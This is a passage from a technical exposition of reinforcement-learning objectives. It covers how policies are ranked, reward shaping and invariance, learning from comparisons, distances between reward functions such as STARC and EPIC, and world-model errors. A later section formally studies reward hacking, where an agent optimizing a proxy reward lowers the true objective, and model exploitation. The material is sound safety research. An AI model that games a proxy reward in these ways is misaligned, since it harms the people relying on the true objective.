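| Small distance to a target | $-\lvert x\rvert$ | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional value-at-risk | $\min(x, 0)$ | Yes | Yes |
| Small squared distance to a target | $-x^2$ | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Chance of exceeding a target | 1 if $x > 0$, otherwise 0 | Yes | Not guaranteed |
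| Chance of exceeding it by a margin $c$ | 1 if $x > c$, otherwise 0 | Only without discounting | Not guaranteed |

Optimizing conditional value-at-risk requires an extra search for the right initial stock, because the measure violates the condition on mixtures. Marthe and colleagues showed in 2024 that without stock, dynamic programming can optimize only linear and exponential utilities, even in undiscounted tasks with a last step. Exponential utilities work because $e^{\lambda(\text{past} + \text{future})}$ is a product, so the past multiplies the utility of every possible future by the same factor.

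A greedy method can fail when the objective is the chance of exceeding a target and there is no last step. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 now or wait, and Alice cares only whether it ever collects. Waiting one step and then collecting is always as good as collecting now, so the method may wait at every step and never collect.

Stock also helps to turn an objective about the total into a reward for each step. Suppose the agent should collect exactly three apples, without discounting. Each apple adds 1 to a stock that starts at −3, and the score is minus the stock's distance from zero. The objective is to maximize the final score. Rewarding the agent with the change in score at each step gives it 1 for each of the first three apples and −1 for every further one. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that such a conversion is possible only for expected utilities that meet the discount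 condition. With a last step and no discounting, their distributional method can also optimize an objective that no such reward represents, the rule that every nonzero chance of a negative return is equally unacceptable.

### Learning temporal-logic objectives

If Alice knows the transition probabilities, she can compute a best policy for a temporal-logic formula. Standard methods convert the formula into a finite machine that tracks progress, then maximize the probability that the combined system satisfies it. Learning a best policy from experience is harder. Suppose one action always keeps a robot working and another has a one-in-$N$ chance of breaking it at each step. Under the objective "never break", always taking the safe action scores 1 and always taking the other scores 0, however large $N$ is. The agent typically needs about $N$ tries to see a break, and it doesn't know $N$, so no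 fixed number of tries is enough to reliably tell the actions apart.

Discounting removes this difficulty. If each working step earns 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a one-in-a-million chance of breaking lowers the return only from 10 to about 9.9999, so an agent that can't tell the actions apart loses almost nothing. Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved in 2022 that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy from a number of samples fixed in advance only if a bounded number of steps can settle whether the formula holds, as with "take action 2 within ten steps". Methods for other formulas may still converge, but there is no guarantee of how soon.

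### Priorities and convex objectives

For a lexicographic objective, the agent can find the actions in each state that are best for the top priority, then choose among them by the next priority. In an example from Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route, but takes the higher reward where both routes are equally safe. They also list several algorithms, including a family that Joar Skalse and others presented in 2022 with convergence proofs and benchmark tests.

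Strict priority is difficult to apply to learned estimates because they rarely tie. If two equally safe actions have estimated safety of 0.9001 and 0.8999, the second priority has no effect on the choice between them. An algorithm by Wray and colleagues (2015) allows some slack in each objective, so both actions would remain available. This makes learning practical, but it replaces strict priority with a tolerance that the designer has to choose.

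Lexicographic objectives can still be optimized by a deterministic policy, but with constraints the best stationary policy may have to randomize. For example, if Alice wants action 2 taken as often as possible but a noise limit allows it on at most half of the visits to state 1, the best stationary policy randomizes with $p = 1/2$.

Another tractable family of preorders ranks policies by a concave function of the occupancy measure. Researchers call these problems convex because maximizing the score is the same as minimizing its negative, which is convex. Suppose Alice wants the agent to take action 2 on 30% of its visits to state 1, and the score is $-(p - 0.3)^2$, where $p$ is the actual fraction. No Markov reward makes only such policies optimal, but a changing reward can lead to them. In each round, the designer rewards whichever action is below its target, finds the best policy for that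 reward, and averages it with the earlier ones. Starting from $p = 0$, the averages are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 2/5 and so on, converging to 0.3. In 2019, Elad Hazan and colleagues used this approach to make agents explore as evenly as possible.

Without concavity, the method can stop at a policy that is not the best. If the score is $(p - 0.4)^2$ and the agent starts at $p = 0.3$, every small improvement leads towards $p = 0$, which scores 0.16, while $p = 1$ scores 0.36.

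### Learning from comparisons

A bare ranking of policies gives an agent much less to learn from than a reward. After a bad run of twenty steps, the ranking doesn't show which step was at fault. An arbitrary ranking also has no structure to speed up the search. Establishing that one policy is best requires comparisons in which every other policy loses or ties at least once. With ten states and four actions, that takes 1,048,575 comparisons.

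A full ranking does supply a direction of improvement, which is why Subramani and colleagues expect it to be more useful for training than an optimal policy alone. *Rank-based search* tries several variations of the current policy, ranks them and moves towards the better ones. In the two-state example, if the current policy is (0.5, 0.5), the variations might be (0.6, 0.5), (0.5, 0.6), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.4). Under $J = 10p + 5q$, the first two rank highest, and their average, (0.55, 0.55), becomes the new policy. The cube of $J$ leads to the same step, and so does the lexicographic ranking, which has no score. In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents for video games and simulated robots with a search that replaced returns with their ranks. However, rank-based search stalls when all the nearby policies tie.

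In most systems that learn from people, people compare trajectories, not policies. Trajectories are easier to compare, but a ranking of trajectories doesn't determine a ranking of policies. Suppose Alice ranks three trajectories as bad, fair and good. Utilities of 0, 1 and 3 fit her ranking, and so do 0, 2 and 3. A policy with an even chance of producing the bad or the good trajectory has an expected utility of 1.5, which is higher than the utility of the fair trajectory in the first case and lower in the second.

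Reward modeling estimates the sizes of utility differences, which a preorder leaves out, from how often people disagree or change their minds. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, Alice picks the better trajectory 73% of the time if the gap in utility is 1, and 88% of the time if it is 2. If she never made a mistake, her answers would reveal only the order. If her mistakes depend on how hard the difference is to see, the fitted gaps reflect that difficulty as well as how much better one trajectory is.

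Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that existing performance guarantees for learning from preferences assume that people's answers are based on a hidden reward, an assumption they consider unrealistic and hard to verify. They cite methods that train a policy from comparisons without a separate reward model as a sign that agents may not need one. Their theorem shows that a best policy can exist without a reward, but it doesn't establish how many comparisons an agent needs to find it.

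Comparing single runs can also favour the wrong policy, since the policy that wins more often may have the lower expected return. Alice could compare batches of runs instead. Each answer would take longer, but she would be judging the policies rather than single runs.

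## When do two objectives rank policies alike, and can one replace another?

Learning from comparisons rarely recovers the exact rewards behind Alice's answers. If an objective is a ranking of policies, it doesn't need to, because two reward functions that rank all policies identically represent the same objective, even if their rewards differ greatly.

### Changes that keep the whole ranking

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue ways to change a reward function. Three of them leave the ranking of policies in a fixed environment as it was:

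- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each transition.
- *Redistribution over next states* changes the rewards for the transitions that can follow a state and action, but keeps their average. Rewards for impossible transitions can change freely.

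In the two-state example with $J = 10p + 5q$, tripling every reward gives $J = 30p + 15q$. Rewards can also be redistributed. Action 2 in state 1 used to earn 2 whatever the next state was, but it could instead earn 4 if the next state is 1 and 0 if it is 2. The average is still 2, so $J$ doesn't change.

Shaping can make a reward function look completely different. Let $\Phi(1) = 10$ and $\Phi(2) = 0$, with $\gamma = 0.9$:

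| Transition | Amount added | New reward for action 1 | New reward for action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 to state 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| State 1 to state 2 | −10 | −10 | −8 |
| State 2 to state 1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| State 2 to state 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

State 2 now seems far more rewarding than state 1, but along any trajectory the added amounts cancel except for the first potential:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

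The agent starts in each state half the time, so every policy loses 5 and the new return is $10p + 5q - 5$. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this cancellation to show that if a designer is even slightly unsure about every reward, infinitely many plausible reward functions rank policies the same way.

The cancellation requires all policies to share a starting distribution. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that if two distributions over trajectories have different starting distributions, some potential reverses the preference between them. For example, Policy 22 is worth more from state 1 (15.5) than from state 2 (14.5), but after the shaping above it is worth less from state 1 (5.5) than from state 2 (14.5). The potential must also be zero wherever a task ends. Adding 1 to every reward is shaping with a potential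 of −10 everywhere, which doesn't change the ranking of policies if the task never ends. If the task ends when the vacuum cleaner docks, the same bonus rewards it for delaying docking.

Skalse and Abate proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that combinations of these three changes are the only ones that preserve the whole ranking, provided that the agent can reach every state. Counting degrees of freedom in the two-state example shows why this is plausible. A reward function there consists of eight numbers, one for each transition. Redistribution accounts for four degrees of freedom, one for each state and action, and shaping accounts for another two, one for each state. The remaining two are $a$ and $b$, the gains from switching to action 2 in each state. Scaling changes the length of $(a, b)$ but not its direction, which determines the ranking.

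### Changes that keep only the best policies

Many more changes preserve the optimal policies and disturb the ranking below them. Skalse and colleagues describe all of them with a recipe. Choose any number $\Psi(s)$ for each state, which will be the state's new optimal value. Then choose new rewards $R'$ so that

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a)}\,[R'(s, a, s') + \gamma\Psi(s')] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before.

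In the two-state example, let $\Psi(1) = 14.5$ and $\Psi(2) = 15.5$. The average value of the next state is 15, or 13.5 after discounting, so the reward for action 2 must be 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. The reward for action 1 can be anything lower than that for action 2 in each state, so we keep it at 0. The new return is $5p + 10q$. Policy 22 is still the best, but 12 now ranks above 21.

Policy 22 ranks first for any positive $a$ and $b$, so knowing the optimal policy only narrows the direction of $(a, b)$ to a quarter of the circle. Because training often stops before reaching the optimum, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to preserve the whole ordering of policies.

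### What rankings and behaviour reveal about a reward

These results also limit what anyone can learn about a reward, even from unlimited data. A complete ranking of stationary policies determines the reward only up to scaling, shaping and redistribution. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that in a single-step problem, such as a language model answering a prompt, the ranking determines the rewards up to a single positive scale factor and a separate constant for each prompt. The proof uses randomized policies. Suppose three responses to a prompt have rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Always giving the middle response ties with giving the best one a third of the time and the worst one otherwise, so any reward with the same ranking must also put the middle response a third of the way from the worst to the best. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the ranking,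 because each policy gives exactly one response.

An observer can learn less about the reward from perfect behaviour than from imperfect behaviour. An optimal agent in the two-state example always takes action 2, which shows only that $a$ and $b$ are positive. If the agent instead follows a softmax policy with $\beta = 1$, it takes action 2 on 88% of visits to state 1 and 73% of visits to state 2. An observer who knows $\beta$ can work out from these figures that action 2 has a value 2 higher than action 1 in state 1 and 1 higher in state 2. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that learning from such behaviour recovers the true ordering of policies if the assumed model of behaviour is correct. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the underlying result to continuous states and actions, where the reward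 can also vary on events with probability zero.

### When the transition probabilities change

Scaling and shaping preserve the ranking under any transition probabilities, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Redistribution does not. Let action 2 in state 1 earn −4 if the next state is 1 and 8 if it is 2. The average is 2, so in the original environment this is the same objective as before. Now suppose that every state after the first is state 1 with probability 3/4. The average falls to −1, and the two rewards give

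$$J_{\text{original}} = 14.5p + 2.75q, \qquad J_{\text{redistributed}} = -7.25p + 2.75q.$$

The best policy is 22 under the first and 12 under the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities differ between the two environments, redistribution can give an action any average reward in the new environment without changing its average reward in the old one. A reward learned in a simulator may therefore rank policies perfectly there and be useless on a real robot. Redistribution is impossible if rewards depend only on the state and action, but shaping can still mislead. For example, the potentials above add −5.5 on average in state 1 and 4.5 in state 2. Written as a fixed reward for each state, these amounts don't affect the ranking of policies while the agent can't influence where it goes, but they would give it an incentive to move to state 2 once it could.

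Errors about the environment also affect attempts to infer a reward from a person's behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that when common learning methods assume the wrong transition probabilities or discount factor for that person, they are not generally guaranteed to find a reward with the right optimal policies, however small the error.

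### Hackable proxies

If two rewards don't rank policies identically, one might still be a safe substitute for the other. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

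Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then increases value under the proxy but decreases it under the true reward. A proxy is not hackable merely because two policies have equal value under one of the two rewards and different values under the other.

In the paper's example, a robot chooses which rooms to clean out of three, and each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in the rooms' importance can also be hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning only the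 kitchen.

Even the safe proxies fail once the robot can randomize. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom ranks a 50% chance of cleaning the attic above certainly cleaning the kitchen, although their true values are 0.5 and 1, respectively. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stationary policies, including randomized ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or at least one of them is trivial.

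In the two-state example, if the returns of two non-trivial rewards rise fastest in directions that aren't parallel, some movement across the square raises one return and lowers the other. For example, with a true return of $10p + 5q$ and a proxy of $5p + 10q$, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6) raises the proxy from 7.5 to 8 and lowers the true return from 7.5 to 7. If the directions are opposite, every movement that raises one return lowers the other, and if they are the same, the two returns always rise and fall together. The same reasoning applies to other environments because expected return is linear in the occupancy measure.

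An even shorter argument works if policies may have memory. Two non-trivial, unhackable rewards must share a best and a worst policy, so we can compare every other policy with coin tosses, fair or biased, between those two. A fair toss between 22 and 11 is worth 7.5 under both the true return and the proxy, but 21 is worth 10 under the true return and 5 under the proxy, so the two rewards rank 21 and the toss in opposite orders. Two rewards avoid every such reversal only if each policy's value lies the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both, which makes their rankings identical.

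The true return and the proxy can rank even good policies differently. The policies (0.95, 1) and (1, 0.92) both come within 1 of the maximum on both returns, but the true return ranks the second higher, by 14.6 to 14.5, while the proxy ranks the first higher, by 14.75 to 14.2. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem holds for any set of policies that contains a small solid region of policy space, such as all nearly optimal policies or all nearly deterministic ones.

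For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues use rotations to prove that every reward forms an unhackable pair with some non-trivial reward that ranks the policies differently. In the example with four corners, rotating the true direction (10, 5) towards (5, 10) leaves the ranking unchanged until the direction reaches (1, 1), where 21 and 12 tie. A proxy with this direction gives $22 \succ 21 \sim 12 \succ 11$, which is unhackable because it adds a tie without reversing any preference. Rotating the other way leads to $21 \sim 22 \succ 11 \sim 12$, which is also unhackable.

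*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to this theorem: the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. For example, the policies (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1, 0) differ only in $p$. Every non-trivial reward ranks them in that order or in reverse, so any two such rewards either agree completely or are hackable.

### Is one disagreement too many?

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". In the two-state example, the proxy $10p + 5.1q$ is hackable because it ranks policy 12 above policy (0.505, 0), while the true return ranks it below. But the true returns of these policies are 5 and 5.05, and the proxy reverses the order of only about one in 400 random pairs of policies.

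The definition also ignores which policies training is likely to find. In their example, a dishwashing robot might do enormous good with a policy that solves climate change, but a proxy for clean dishes would rank that policy low. This disagreement hardly matters, because the robot would never discover the policy while learning to wash dishes. Simple policies that the proxy underrates are more worrying, because the agent may find them early in training, when both returns are rising. People may then come to trust the proxy before further optimization lowers the true return.

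A looser test compares the proxy's optimal policy with a trusted reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes correcting a proxy in rounds, using human comparisons. Under its assumptions, once a round leaves the optimal policy unchanged, that policy does at least as well as the reference under the true reward. The proxy $5p + 10q$ ranks 12 and 21 in the wrong order, but it passes any such test because its optimal policy, 22, is also optimal under the true reward.

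Skalse and colleagues conclude from the strict test that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They therefore recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating the policy before deployment. The theorem supports checking the policy, but it doesn't show how much harm to expect from a particular proxy.

### Measuring how far apart two rankings are

Simply subtracting one reward function from another is a poor measure of how differently they rank policies. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 moves them far away without changing the ranking, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same action are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, therefore remove irrelevant differences before measuring. In one version, they first replace each reward with

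$$c(R)(s, a, s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim T(s,a)}\,[R(s, a, S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')],$$

where $V^{\pi}$ is the value function of some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. Averaging over next states removes redistribution and the value terms remove shaping. They then divide by the overall size of the result, which removes scaling, and measure the distance between the two standardized rewards. This distance is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies identically.

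For $J = 10p + 5q$ and a random $\pi$, the first step gives action 2 a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2, and gives action 1 rewards of $-1$ and $-0.5$. With Euclidean distance, the possible values range from 0 to 2. The last column of the table shows how much true return the agent can lose by switching to a policy that is at least as good under the proxy.

| Proxy return | Distance from $10p + 5q$ | Random pairs reversed | Largest possible loss |
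|---|---|---|---|
| $20p + 10q$ | 0 | None | 0 |
| $10p + 5.1q$ | 0.008 | 0.25% | 0.1 |
| $5p + 10q$ | 0.63 | 21% | 7.5 |
| $-10p - 5q$ | 2 | All except ties | 15 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance $d$ limits this loss in every finite environment. If $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$, then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1, R_2).$$

The constant $U$ depends on the environment, but not on the rewards or policies. In the two-state example, $U = \sqrt{2}$ is large enough. The paper also proves that some pair of policies always has a loss of at least a smaller constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any other measure that satisfies both bounds agrees with this distance up to constant factors.

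EPIC, an earlier measure that Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so it can't remove redistribution. Suppose we take two opposite rewards in the two-state example and, in both, add 1,000 for moving to state 1 and subtract 1,000 for moving to state 2. These changes average out to zero and affect no policy's return, but they make the two reward functions look almost the same. Their EPIC distance is therefore close to 0, while their STARC distance is still 2.

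Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures of the difference between reward functions on 49,152 pairs, in random environments with 32 states and four actions. They calculated how closely each measure correlated with the loss from optimizing the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for a related measure called DARD, and 0.856 for a STARC measure that used the same kind of distance. A STARC measure with a different distance reached 0.873. These losses involved only optimal policies, so the experiment didn't test the broader guarantee about all pairs of policies.

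Estimates were much less accurate in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states. A shaped copy of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.90 from it, although the actual distance is 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. This order is correct, which is enough for choosing among candidate rewards. But an estimate of 0.90 for two equivalent objectives is too inaccurate to certify that a proxy is safe. The calculation also requires the true reward, so it is mainly useful for evaluating learning methods on tasks where that reward is already known.

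*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) develops another distance between reward functions for cases where the data cover few of the possible transitions. It bounds the loss from using a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward, and this loss approaches zero as the distance does.

### The right reward in the wrong model

An agent can also rank policies incorrectly when its reward is correct. Many agents plan with a learned *world model*, which predicts the next state. Suppose the true return is $10p + 5q$, but the model predicts state 1 with probability 3/4 at every step. The agent then calculates the return as $14.5p + 2.75q$. It ranks (0.4, 0) above 12 because their calculated returns are 5.8 and 2.75, although their true returns are 4 and 5.

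*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls such a reversal *model exploitation* and proves a theorem like the one for hackable rewards. Over all stationary policies, a model avoids exploitation only if it gives the true ranking or if one of the two rankings is trivial. The earlier proof doesn't apply here because return isn't linear in the transition probabilities. The new proof uses how each return responds to small changes in the policy. If the two returns ever rise fastest in different directions, some small change improves one and worsens the other. If the directions always match, the rankings are identical. This argument also covers hackable rewards. For finite sets of policies, there is no general guarantee that a useful unexploitable model exists.

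The paper also offers a graded version, which ignores reversals unless both returns differ by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's predicted probability of any next-step event is off by at most 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the highest possible return is 10, and the bound excludes reversals larger than about 0.83. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible return is 100, and the bound excludes only reversals larger than about 50. The bound is tight, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ even a model with errors this small can badly misorder policies.
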